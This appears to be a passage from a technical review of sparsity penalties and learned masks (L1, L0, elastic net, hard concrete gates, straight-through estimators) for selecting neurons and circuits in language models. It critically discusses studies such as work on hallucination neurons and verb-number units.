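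Louizos and colleagues make the same comparison for the parameters of a neural network. L1 produces sparsity by shrinking values, whereas L0 penalizes a parameter only for being non-zero, regardless of its size. They also point out that the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two long-established rules for choosing between statistical models, are L0 penalties with particular values of λ.

A simple way to reduce the harm from L1 shrinkage is to use the penalty only to choose the units, then refit their weights without it. In the example, this restores the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0). Refitting can't bring back a unit that the penalty wrongly removed.

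### Duplicate units

So far each unit has contributed something of its own. Now add two units with identical activations, so that only the sum of their weights matters, and let the best-fitting sum be 0.6. The part of the loss that concerns these twins is

½ (a₅ + a₆ − 0.6)² + penalty.

Squared L2 splits the weight equally between twin units, because the squares of two 0.3 weights sum to 0.18, while the square of a single 0.6 weight is 0.36. After shrinkage at λ = 0.4, each twin gets 0.6 / 2.8 ≈ 0.21.

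Under L1 the sum shrinks to 0.4, and every split has the same penalty, so the weights (0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3) are equally good solutions. In practice two units are rarely identical, and small random variations in the data, such as a few examples where one unit fits slightly better, can give that unit all of the weight.

L0 keeps one twin at 0.6 and drops the other, because keeping both would add 0.02 to the loss without improving anything. The penalty is the same whichever twin is kept, so the choice depends on the starting values or the order of the search.

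A set that includes only one of two duplicate units contains all the information needed for the prediction, but it can be incomplete, just as an explanation can be incomplete if it names only one of two identical circuits.

Squared L2 has a different problem with duplicates, because it splits the weight among them. If ten identical units share the signal of 0.6, each gets a weight of 0.6 / 10.8 ≈ 0.056, the same as unit 3, whose signal is only 0.1. A cut-off that keeps the two largest weights would then select units 1 and 2 and miss the strongest signal in the data.

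### Elastic net

The elastic net adds both penalties, λ₁‖a‖₁ + λ₂‖a‖₂². The L1 part removes weak units and the squared L2 part settles how duplicates share the weight. For a unit on its own, the result is

a_i = max(g_i − λ₁, 0) / (1 + 2λ₂).

With λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.1, unit 1 gets 0.25, unit 2 gets about 0.08, units 3 and 4 get zero, and the twins get about 0.18 each.

| Penalty | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Twins |
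|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Any split of 0.6 |
| Squared L2, λ = 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.21 and 0.21 |
| L1, λ = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Any split of 0.4 |
| L0, λ = 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 and 0, or 0 and 0.6 |
| Elastic net, λ₁ = 0.2, λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 |

When the L1 and L2 penalties are combined, both shrink the coefficients of the selected units, and the researcher has to choose two penalty weights instead of one. The set is also larger than prediction requires, since it includes both of two nearly identical units. That is a fault only if the researcher wants the shortest sufficient list rather than all the units involved.

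### Choosing neurons with a penalised classifier

The most direct use of these penalties on language models is sparse regression. A researcher records the activations of many neurons on many inputs, labels each input for some property, and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe gives each neuron a coefficient, and penalizing the coefficients produces a short list or a ranking of neurons. Unlike the loss in GAN Dissection, the probe's loss doesn't measure the effect of changing a neuron.

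In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used an elastic net for this purpose. They studied translation and language models built from LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was common before transformers. The classifier predicted a property of each word, such as its part of speech. They chose the elastic net because they expected some properties to depend on single specialised neurons and others on groups of correlated ones, and L1 alone would tend to keep one neuron from each group.

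They set both penalty weights to 0.00001 after trying a grid of values on English parts of speech. This penalty was mild, lowering the classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4% of words. A λ₁ of 0.001 would have lowered it to about 83%, and a λ₁ of 0.1 to 14.3%. They then sorted the neurons by the absolute size of their coefficients and kept the top 10%, 15% or 20%, so a cut-off decided the size of the set here too, despite the L1 term.

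The translation model has about 2,000 neurons in this analysis, so the top 10% is about 200. Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. They zeroed all other activations and ran the classifier as it was, and they also trained a new classifier on the selected neurons alone. The accuracies for English parts of speech, compared with 93.5% for all neurons, were:

| Share of neurons kept | Top, others zeroed | Bottom, others zeroed | Top, retrained | Bottom, retrained |
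|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

The ranking clearly puts informative neurons first, but the information is widely spread. Classifiers retrained on only the 10% of neurons ranked last still reach 80.6% accuracy. The margin over a simple method is also small. Giving every word its most frequent tag, without looking at any neuron, is right 91.6% of the time, more often than the classifier retrained on the top 20%. The information was more concentrated in the German language model, where retrained classifiers reached 87.2% with the top 10% of neurons and 41.7% with the bottom 10%.

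The number of neurons per property varied widely. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that together account for a quarter of the total coefficient size for each property. Names of months needed a couple of neurons and the end of a sentence fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. Any fixed cut-off, like the 20 units in GAN Dissection, would not reflect these differences.

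### Predictive neurons and neurons the model uses

Dalvi and colleagues also ablated neurons in the translation model itself, in the order given by the part-of-speech ranking. Translation quality fell faster than when they ablated the neurons that mattered least to the model, but more slowly than when they used a ranking based on how closely neurons matched counterparts in separately trained models, which required no labels. This test shows that the part-of-speech neurons matter for translation, but to show that they matter because they encode parts of speech, one would have to check whether ablating them causes part-of-speech errors. In some preliminary experiments, Dalvi and colleagues switched the output between present and past tense by changing neurons tied to verb tense.

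Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested the ranking more directly in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, a transformer that represents each word with 768 numbers in every layer, and studied grammatical attributes such as number and gender in nine languages. They compared a slightly modified version of Dalvi and colleagues' ranking with two others. One came from a classifier that assumes each neuron's activations follow a bell-shaped distribution. The other used no classifier and ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between values of the attribute.

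The ranking by averages didn't do especially well at prediction. But when Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons of each ranking and watched the model's predictions for the attribute, the ranking by averages was better than either classifier at identifying neurons the model uses. One possible reason is that a regression coefficient reflects what a neuron adds once the classifier already has the others, which may have little to do with the neuron's role in the network. The difference in averages doesn't depend on the other neurons, so if two neurons have the same activations and one ranks high, the other does too.

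Antverg and Belinkov also found that a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of the neuron ranking it uses. In some cases, one classifier using a random or even reversed ranking beat another using its own best ranking. A strong result from a small set of neurons may therefore be due to the classifier rather than the choice of neurons.

### Fixing the number of neurons

A researcher can also choose the number of units directly instead of choosing λ. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k non-zero coefficients. This applies L0 as a limit instead of a penalty. In the four-unit example, k = 2 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0), the same weights as an L0 penalty with λ = 0.02. The limit lets the researcher find out how well the best set of a chosen size predicts. With a penalty, the researcher chooses the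 amount each unit adds to the loss, and the search determines the size.

Finding the best k neurons is NP-hard, but exact algorithms work in practice for small k. Gurnee and colleagues used one that can prove its answer optimal. To save computation, they first filtered neurons by the difference in average activation between inputs with and without the property, so the proof covers only the neurons that passed the filter. For larger k, they started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest coefficients, retraining the classifier each time. After selecting neurons by any method, they trained a new logistic regression on them, so the final coefficients did not come from the selection step.

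They applied this to more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Changing k shows how concentrated a property is. In the middle layers, single neurons appeared to be dedicated to broad properties of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. The early layers represented many properties, including particular compound words such as "social security", through combinations of neurons that each also responded to unrelated things. Larger models had sparser representations on average, but only some properties gained a dedicated neuron with scale. Others split into finer properties, and many stayed as they were.

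The labels limit what such a probe can establish, even when the set of neurons is provably optimal. If the data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If the other examples are random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat the selected neurons as candidates for further study, and say it is not yet possible to show conclusively that a neuron has a single meaning.

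### The search for hallucination neurons

The best-known recent use of L1 for choosing neurons concerns hallucinations, plausible but false statements by a language model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each MLP neuron's share of its layer's output by dividing the length of the vector that the neuron adds by the length of the layer's whole output vector. They averaged this share over the words that state the answer, and separately over the rest of the response.

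Gao and colleagues then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else. (The printed formula labels the true responses as positive, but the text says the opposite, so one of the two is presumably a mistake.) They call the neurons with positive coefficients H-Neurons. These make up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 348,160 MLP neurons, the proportion is 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 neurons.

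| Model | H-Neurons per 1,000 neurons | Accuracy with H-Neurons | Accuracy with as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 82.7% | 68.4% |

These figures are for new trivia answers, half of them false, so guessing would give 50%. The classifiers also did better than random neurons on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, most did very well, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1% of the time, worse than guessing. A comparison with random neurons shows that the selected neurons are informative, but not that they are special, because another well-chosen set might do equally well.

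Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's score on trivia questions with the H-Neurons suppressed. With a weak penalty, the classifier would have selected neurons that the model needs for other purposes, and with a strong one it would have missed relevant neurons. The number of H-Neurons therefore depends partly on this compromise and is not a direct measurement of how many neurons are involved in hallucination.

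Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version, with a fixed penalty weight and different labelling rules. They kept between two and nine neurons, depending on the model and the questions. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random false answer a higher score than a random true one, where 0.5 is chance. Nine neurons in Gemma reached 0.811 on trivia and eight reached 0.974 on biomedical questions, but four reached only 0.628 on a set of web searches. The two studies therefore identified different numbers of hallucination neurons for trivia in the same model, roughly 35 in the first and nine in the second.

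Cavus and colleagues then checked for the problem with duplicates, which they trace to a 2005 paper by Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie on L1 regression and the elastic net. Of 22 neurons selected in three runs on Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron the search had left out. They also trained the classifier with an L2 penalty and took the same number of neurons from the top of its ranking. The two sets shared one of ten neurons for trivia, two of eight for biomedicine and none of four for web searches. The example with ten identical units shows how this can happen. L1 may put a group's whole weight on one member, while L2 divides it among all of them, leaving each with too little to rank high.

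### Changing the neurons to see what happens

Gao and colleagues tested the causal role of H-Neurons by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, gave in to a user's doubts, or carried out harmful requests. These rates generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the neurons were chosen for predicting false answers but tested mainly on other behaviour.

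Two later studies measured factual answers. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) used the same kind of L1 regression to select neurons in six domains, including law, science and computer code. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, zeroing the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate on 200 new questions per domain by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance. Tripling their activations had no larger effect. In five models, the classifiers had predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 in other domains. Part of that drop may arise because some tasks ask for a classification, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and a wrong label is quite unlike an invented fact.

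Cavus and colleagues found a small effect. Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, zeroing seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. They take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. But the drop is surprising, because if the neurons cause false answers, switching them off should make the model more accurate. Accuracy may have fallen because they kept every neuron with a non-zero coefficient, which could include neurons that predict true answers. Zeroing the neurons may also have damaged the model's general abilities, which they acknowledge they didn't test.

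Cavus and colleagues used random neurons as their control, and these are unlikely to be near-duplicates of the selected ones. They propose a stricter comparison with neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but they haven't carried it out. If zeroing those correlated neurons changed the answers just as much, the L1 penalty would have picked one of several equally good sets.

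## Training masks that end fully on or fully off

An L0 penalty gives gradient descent no slope to follow, because a small change to a non-zero weight leaves the count of units the same. Requiring every weight to be exactly 0 or 1 removes the slope from the rest of the loss too. The search then has to adjust a score for each unit and switch the unit on when its score passes a threshold, so nearly every small change to a score leaves the mask, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. The main remedies either make the mask random during training or use an artificial slope for the threshold. In this section, 1 means that a unit is kept and 0 that it is ablated, unless stated otherwise.

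### Random masks and the score-function estimator

Suppose each unit i is on with probability π_i. The expected number of units in the mask is the sum of these probabilities, which has a slope of 1 for each unit. For a single unit, the expected loss with the penalty is

π L(1) + (1 − π) L(0) + λπ,

where L(1) is the loss with the unit on and L(0) the loss with it off. The slope is L(1) − L(0) + λ, so training lowers π whenever the unit improves the loss by less than λ. This is the rule that an L0 penalty implies.

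With hundreds of units there are too many masks for an exact average, so the search has to estimate the slope from a few random ones. The score-function estimator, usually called REINFORCE, runs the model with a random mask and multiplies the loss by the slope of that mask's log-probability. It needs no gradient through the model, but its estimates are noisy. For example, ignoring the penalty, the true slope for one unit with π = 0.5, L(1) = 1.0 and L(0) = 1.1 is −0.1. A draw with the unit on gives an estimate of 1.0 / 0.5 = 2.0, and a draw with it off gives −1.1 / 0.5 = −2.2. These average to the true slope, but each is off by 2.1.

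Subtracting the average loss of 1.05 before multiplying gives −0.1 on both draws. In a real model this correction is far from perfect, because hundreds of other units switching on and off at the same time also change the loss. Louizos and colleagues point out that better corrections require extra models or several runs of the network per step.

### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues avoid most of this noise with a gate that is random but changes smoothly with its setting. They call it the hard concrete gate. For each unit, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

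s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β),

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ,

z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts log α, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. The temperature β controls how strongly s gathers near 0 and 1. Louizos and colleagues set β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1.

The second line stretches s from the range (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1), and the third clips the result to between 0 and 1. Any s below about 0.083 therefore becomes exactly 0, and any s above about 0.917 becomes exactly 1. Without the stretch, the gate could come close to zero but never reach it, and even a small value may let some information through.

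With log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s ≈ 0.04 and a gate of 0. A draw of 0.7 gives s ≈ 0.78 and a gate of about 0.84, and a draw of 0.9 gives a gate of 1. For the draw of 0.7, raising log α slightly raises the gate slightly, so the gradient of the loss can reach log α. The other two draws pass back no gradient because their gates are clipped. Over many draws, the average gate rises smoothly with log α, so training can still succeed.

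The penalty doesn't depend on the draw at all. The probability that a gate is non-zero has an exact formula,

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)),

which is σ(log α + 1.60) with these settings. The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities.

After training, the random number has to go. Louizos and colleagues use the gate

ẑ = min(1, max(0, σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)).

*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) uses σ(log α / β) instead of σ(log α), which makes the final gate the median of the random gate.

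| log α | Probability of being non-zero | Gate after training | Median gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

A unit with log α = −3 is clearly out of the set, but one with log α = 0 is non-zero in 83% of draws and ends at half strength, so someone still has to decide whether to include it. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), a study of language models, keeps a unit if log α > β log(−γ/ζ). With the settings above, the cut-off is −1.60, where a unit has a 50% chance of being non-zero.

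Louizos and colleagues trained the gates together with the network's weights because they wanted smaller networks, not explanations. In a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, their method reduced the inputs to 219 and the first hidden layer to 214 neurons, and left the second at 100, with an error rate of 1.4%. To explain a model, researchers freeze it and train only the gates, so that the model doesn't change during the search.

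### The straight-through estimator

Another remedy keeps the mask hard throughout training. Each unit has a score, and the unit is fully on if its score is above a threshold and fully off otherwise. For the backward pass, a technique called the straight-through estimator replaces this flat step with a function that has a slope. *Effective Neural Network L_0 Regularization With BinMask*, by Jia and Rinard (2023), treats the mask as equal to the score, which gives a slope of 1. Other versions use the slope of a sigmoid.

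The model always runs with mask values of exactly 0 or 1, and the mask needs no random draws. The disadvantage is bias, because the slope of the loss at 0 or 1 may not predict the effect of switching the unit. Suppose the loss is (m − 0.4)², where m is one unit's mask value. The loss is 0.16 with the unit off and 0.36 with it on, so off is better. When the unit is on, the slope is 1.2, which pushes the score down until the unit switches off. The slope is then −0.8, which pushes the score back up. The unit keeps switching, and the result depends on when training stops.

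Jia and Rinard report this kind of sensitivity when choosing input features for classifiers. They therefore average each unit's mask over recent steps and keep the unit if the average is at least 0.5. In the example, the unit is on about 40% of the time, so this rule correctly removes it. Jia and Rinard acknowledge that the straight-through estimator lacks a rigorous theory, but it performed about as well as more complicated methods in their tests.

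*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a different way to reduce the bias. In each run, the method sets most connections to 0 or 1, gives a few a random value in between, and uses the slopes from only those few. With the other connections held fixed, the average slope of any smooth loss from 0 to 1 is L(1) − L(0). In the example, this average is 0.2, exactly the harm from switching the unit on. On two tasks in GPT-2 small, the method found circuits with a lower loss than hard concrete gates did at any given number of connections.

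### Choosing a penalty weight or choosing a size

As with k-sparse probes, the user can choose the size of the set instead of λ. In a search by gradient descent, the program then has to find λ itself, and the objective becomes

min over masks, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(mask) + λ(size − K),

where K is the largest size allowed and λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. After each step the program updates it by

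λ ← max(0, λ + η(size − K)).

Suppose the target is 30% of the units, the current mask includes 80%, and the step size η is 0.01. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. It keeps rising until dropping units becomes worthwhile, and falls once the mask is below 30%.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues compared the penalized and constrained approaches on image classifiers with hard concrete gates. In one network, more than 80% of the gates stayed active as λ increased by several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. In a much smaller network, they searched for the λ that would leave 50% of the gates active. Even when they started from a range known to contain that λ, they needed at least six full training runs to come within one percentage point. The constrained version usually came close to its target in one run. Repeating the search takes less computation when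 the model is frozen and only the mask is trained, but it still involves trial and error.

Some sizes are impossible to reach with any fixed λ. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.0 with no units, 0.7 with one, 0.6 with two and 0.2 with three. The best choice is three units when λ is below 0.25, one unit when λ is between 0.25 and 0.3, and none above that, so no λ selects two. With a limit of two units, the best solution has a loss of 0.6, but a changing multiplier may swing back and forth without finding it. Gallego-Posada and colleagues warn of such swings in general but saw them settle quickly in their experiments.

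They did find that the multiplier can overshoot. It grows for as long as the mask is too large, so it may be very high when the mask reaches its target and continue to remove units. They therefore reset it to zero as soon as the mask meets the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) tests a smoother update rule on the same kind of gate. *ConSA* (2026), which selects where a language model can use a more efficient form of attention, adds a term that grows with the square of the distance from the target.

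*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) still uses fixed weights, one for the size of the mask and another for completeness. A constraint makes the size easier to control, but it can leave out units that matter, as can the cut-off at 20 units in GAN Dissection. The remaining loss is the only sign that units are missing.

### Five units that change a verb

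De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, combined hard concrete gates with a size constraint in the first detailed application of such masks to neurons in a language model. Their model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 hidden units, 1,300 in all, which other researchers had trained on English Wikipedia. They looked for a few units that could switch a verb between singular and plural ("admires" and "admire"), and for units that could change the pronoun in sentences such as "The economist … because he", where the person's gender is unspecified.

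As in GAN Dissection, 1 in their mask means that the search intervenes on a unit and 0 that it leaves the unit alone. But the replacement values are not zeros or averages. The search learns them together with the mask, separately for each direction of change. It minimises the ratio

p(d) / p(t),

where d is the word the model originally preferred and t is the alternative. An intervention succeeds if the ratio falls below 1, so that the model now prefers t.

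De Cao and colleagues also added a penalty for disturbing the rest of the sentence. The penalty is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions with and without the intervention. They wanted units that could change the verb but had no other visible role.

They tried intervening only at the subject and also at every word before the verb or pronoun. Training used 11,000 artificial sentences for verbs and 2,673 for pronouns, with 1,000 and 200 others for testing. The averages over three runs were:

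| Task and place of intervention | Units | Predictions flipped | KL divergence with the term | KL divergence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, at the subject | 5.0 | 88.8% | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Verb number, at every word | 3.3 | 99.3% | 0.075 | 0.208 |
| Pronoun gender, at the subject | 5.7 | 95.8% | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Pronoun gender, at every word | 3.3 | 100% | 0.075 | 0.104 |

De Cao and colleagues conclude that the KL term made little difference and that specialised neurons naturally handle these phenomena. That fits the interventions at the subject, where the divergence was small with or without the term. But for verb number at every word, the term cut the divergence by almost two thirds without changing the average number of units, so the side effects there depended heavily on whether the search penalised them. The test also covers only short sentences built from templates,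 so the same units may have other functions in ordinary text.

The hard concrete gates were much faster than REINFORCE. For interventions at the subject, they took 0.5 hours and flipped 92.3% of predictions with 4.3 units on average. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to reach 87.6% with 6 units. With a looser limit, it reached 100% but used 20 units and took 5.2 hours.

De Cao and colleagues repeated the search for verb number at every word 25 times and recorded how often each unit appeared:

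| Unit | Value for singular | Value for plural | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 100% |
| 498 | 0.53 | −0.32 | 100% |
| 776 | −1.00 | 0.52 | 100% |
| 630 | 0.43 | −0.36 | 56% |
| 988 | 0.19 | −1.00 | 44% |
| 224 | −0.67 | 0.48 | 32% |

Three units appeared every time, and a run added one or two others on average. An earlier study by Lakretz and colleagues (2019), which ablated units one at a time, had already identified 776 and 988. De Cao and colleagues count both as rediscovered, although 988 was missing from more than half the runs. Where they intervened only at the subject, neither unit appeared in any of 10 runs. Four others always did: 79, 93, 498 and 630. The search was therefore fairly repeatable for one kind of intervention, but the units it found depended on where the intervention took place. (Why repeated searches disagree is a larger question, which later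 work on circuits examines directly.)

An LSTM's hidden units range from −1 to 1, and several of the learned values are at the edge of that range, including most of those for pronouns. The experiment shows that forcing a few units to such values changes the prediction, but the model may rarely produce these values itself. Changing these units could therefore affect the prediction even if the model normally stores the information elsewhere. De Cao and colleagues suspect that other units store the number or gender and that the selected ones only start the process, because at later words most of the units they plotted had nearly returned to normal. The paper doesn't compare the selected units with five random ones whose replacement values were trained in the same way, which would help show how special the selected ones are.

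The result carried over to other models of the same design. De Cao and colleagues trained five more LSTMs from different random starting weights and ran the search three times on each. On average, the search flipped 88.7% of predictions using 4.7 units.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The LSTM is now an old kind of language model, and 1,300 units is very few by current standards. De Cao and colleagues expected their technique to work on transformers, and later researchers have used the same tools there, though mostly to keep a circuit and ablate the rest instead of forcing a prediction to change. Li and Janson applied hard concrete gates to the connections of GPT-2 small, and Edge Pruning, a related method for finding circuits, does the same. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* learns gates for whole blocks and for the neurons inside them. Closing a block's gate removes all of its neurons. One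 of the paper's tests again concerns gendered pronouns, this time after people's names.

The straight-through estimator has also become common. *SafeSeek* (2026) uses it to look for the parts of language models behind safety-related behaviour. It applies a threshold, for example 0.5, to the underlying scores and an L1 penalty to the same scores. OpenAI researchers have trained masks with a similar step function on models built to have few connections.

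### Gates that stay half open

None of these methods guarantees that every gate ends fully on or fully off. With hard concrete gates, the penalty adds up each gate's probability of being non-zero, and a mask can meet a limit on that total without removing any units. Suppose the limit allows 100 gates an average probability of 0.7. Training could open 70 gates and close 30, or it could give every gate a probability of 0.7. In the second case, each gate's median value is about 0.19, so all 100 units remain in the model at about a fifth of their strength.

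Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw this happen in a large image classifier. When the gates had a learning rate of 0.1, as in the original work by Louizos and colleagues, the medians hardly separated and the final network kept every unit. At a learning rate of 6, many medians moved to 0 or 1. Gallego-Posada and colleagues attribute some of the method's earlier failures to the lower learning rate. Gale, Elsen and Hooker had reported in 2019 that hundreds of experiments on one type of network produced either full accuracy with nothing removed or a sparse network no better than guessing.

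The problem is avoidable. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained hard concrete gates on the weights of BERT, an early transformer, and more than 90% of the gates ended very close to 0 or 1. Their results were not sensitive to λ between 0.1 and 1. De Cao and colleagues added a second constraint as a precaution, which limits the expected number of gates strictly between 0 and 1. *S^3martCirc* (2026) instead adds a term to the loss that pushes each coefficient towards 0 or 1.

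### From a soft mask to a hard one

If some gates are still half open at the end of training, rounding them can change the model's behaviour. Suppose two units are duplicates and the loss is (m₁ + m₂ − 1)², which is lowest when they pass one unit's worth of signal between them. Setting both gates to 0.5 gives a loss of 0. Rounding both up or both down gives a loss of 1, so the resulting list of units fails, even though keeping just one of them would also have given a loss of 0.

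*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026), which studies a different kind of network, calls the change in loss from this conversion the discretisation gap. Its analysis also shows that a soft solution may convert with no gap and still produce a worse hard solution than one the search never found.

The straight-through estimator avoids the gap by applying the hard mask from the start, which is why *SafeSeek* uses it. Random masks can cause a related problem even when every gate is fully on or off, because the model trains under constantly changing masks and then has to work with a single fixed one. Jia and Rinard found that one such method needed to train the network's weights further after fixing the mask. This is unsuitable for explaining a model, because it would change that model. Faithfulness scores should therefore come from the final hard mask on new inputs,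 not from the soft mask at the end of training.

### Starting values and the timing of the penalty

Results also depend on how many gates are expected to be active at the start of training. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained an image classifier twice with a target of 70% active gates. One run started with 92% expected to be active and the other with 99%. Both met the target, but the run that started at 99% had lower error throughout training. The researchers suggest that the other run lost useful capacity before the network had learned anything.

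A straight-through mask can have the opposite problem of changing too late. Jia and Rinard normally start each score at 0.3, with the threshold at 0. On small datasets, the classifiers fitted the training examples before any score had fallen below 0, and the slopes for the inputs became uninformative. They lowered the starting value to 0.02 so the mask could change earlier.

The penalty's timing matters for similar reasons. If it acts strongly too early, it may remove useful units before the loss has identified them. Too high a λ can close every gate in a layer, as happened in some of the fixed-penalty runs of Gallego-Posada and colleagues. Jia and Rinard keep the mask fixed for the first 10% of training. *S^3martCirc*, which also assigns a role to each selected part, first trains only for importance, because roles based on random starting coefficients are unreliable.

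## Keeping units, removing units, and what replaces them

A sparsity penalty favours small sets of units, but the rest of the loss determines what the set has to do. Researchers have used preserving searches, which look for the fewest units that keep a behaviour working when all other units are ablated, and destroying searches, which look for the fewest units whose ablation stops the behaviour. The two searches can return different sets even with the same model, behaviour and penalty. The result also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations.

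### When either unit is enough and when both are needed

Suppose a behaviour depends on only two units, A and B, and scores 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Let the penalty be 0.1 for each selected unit. The preserving search minimises

(1 − score with only the selected units running) + 0.1 × number selected,

and the destroying search minimises

(score with the selected units ablated) + 0.1 × number selected.

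| Units selected | A or B suffices: preserving | A or B suffices: destroying | A and B needed: preserving | A and B needed: destroying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If either unit is enough to produce the behaviour, the preserving search returns only one, because adding the other raises the penalty by 0.1 and improves nothing. The destroying search returns both, because the behaviour continues until both are ablated. If the behaviour needs both units, the preserving search returns both and the destroying search returns one, because ablating either stops the behaviour.

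Real mechanisms can mix the two cases. If a behaviour needs either C alone or both A and B, the smallest set that preserves it is C, and the smallest set whose removal destroys it is C plus either A or B, so neither search finds all three units.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* adds a third case, in which contributions add up. If A and B each supply half of the behaviour, selecting one gives a loss of 0.6 and selecting both gives 0.2, whichever search is used. The paper studies connections between components and calls the three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. It proves that the smallest preserving set contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. The smallest destroying set contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate.

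### Corrupting and restoring one unit at a time

Tests of single units have the same difficulty. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains it with an A-and-B circuit and an A-or-B circuit. Noising means running the model on the normal input but replacing one activation with its value from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with different names. Denoising means running the model on the corrupted input but restoring one activation to its normal value. In an A-and-B circuit, the behaviour needs both units, so noising either one has an effect, but denoising one alone restores nothing. In an A-or-B circuit, either unit is enough, so denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising one alone has no effect. In transformers, an A-and-B circuit can arise when a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and an A-or-B circuit when one head can take over for another.

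*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* turns each test into a search. The noising version is a preserving search, which looks for a set that keeps the output normal when everything outside it is corrupted. The denoising version is a destroying search, which looks for a set that keeps the output corrupted when everything outside it runs normally. The paper applies both to GPT-2 small and classifies connections found only by the preserving search as AND, those found only by the destroying search as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

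Ablating one or two connections into the same component gave the expected results on the task with two names. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from components with the same function, while the AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

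The sorting rule can mislabel connections from OR gates. A preserving search often keeps only one of a gate's connections, while the destroying search keeps them all, so the shared connection would count as ADDER. The labels also become unreliable when one circuit is much larger than the other.

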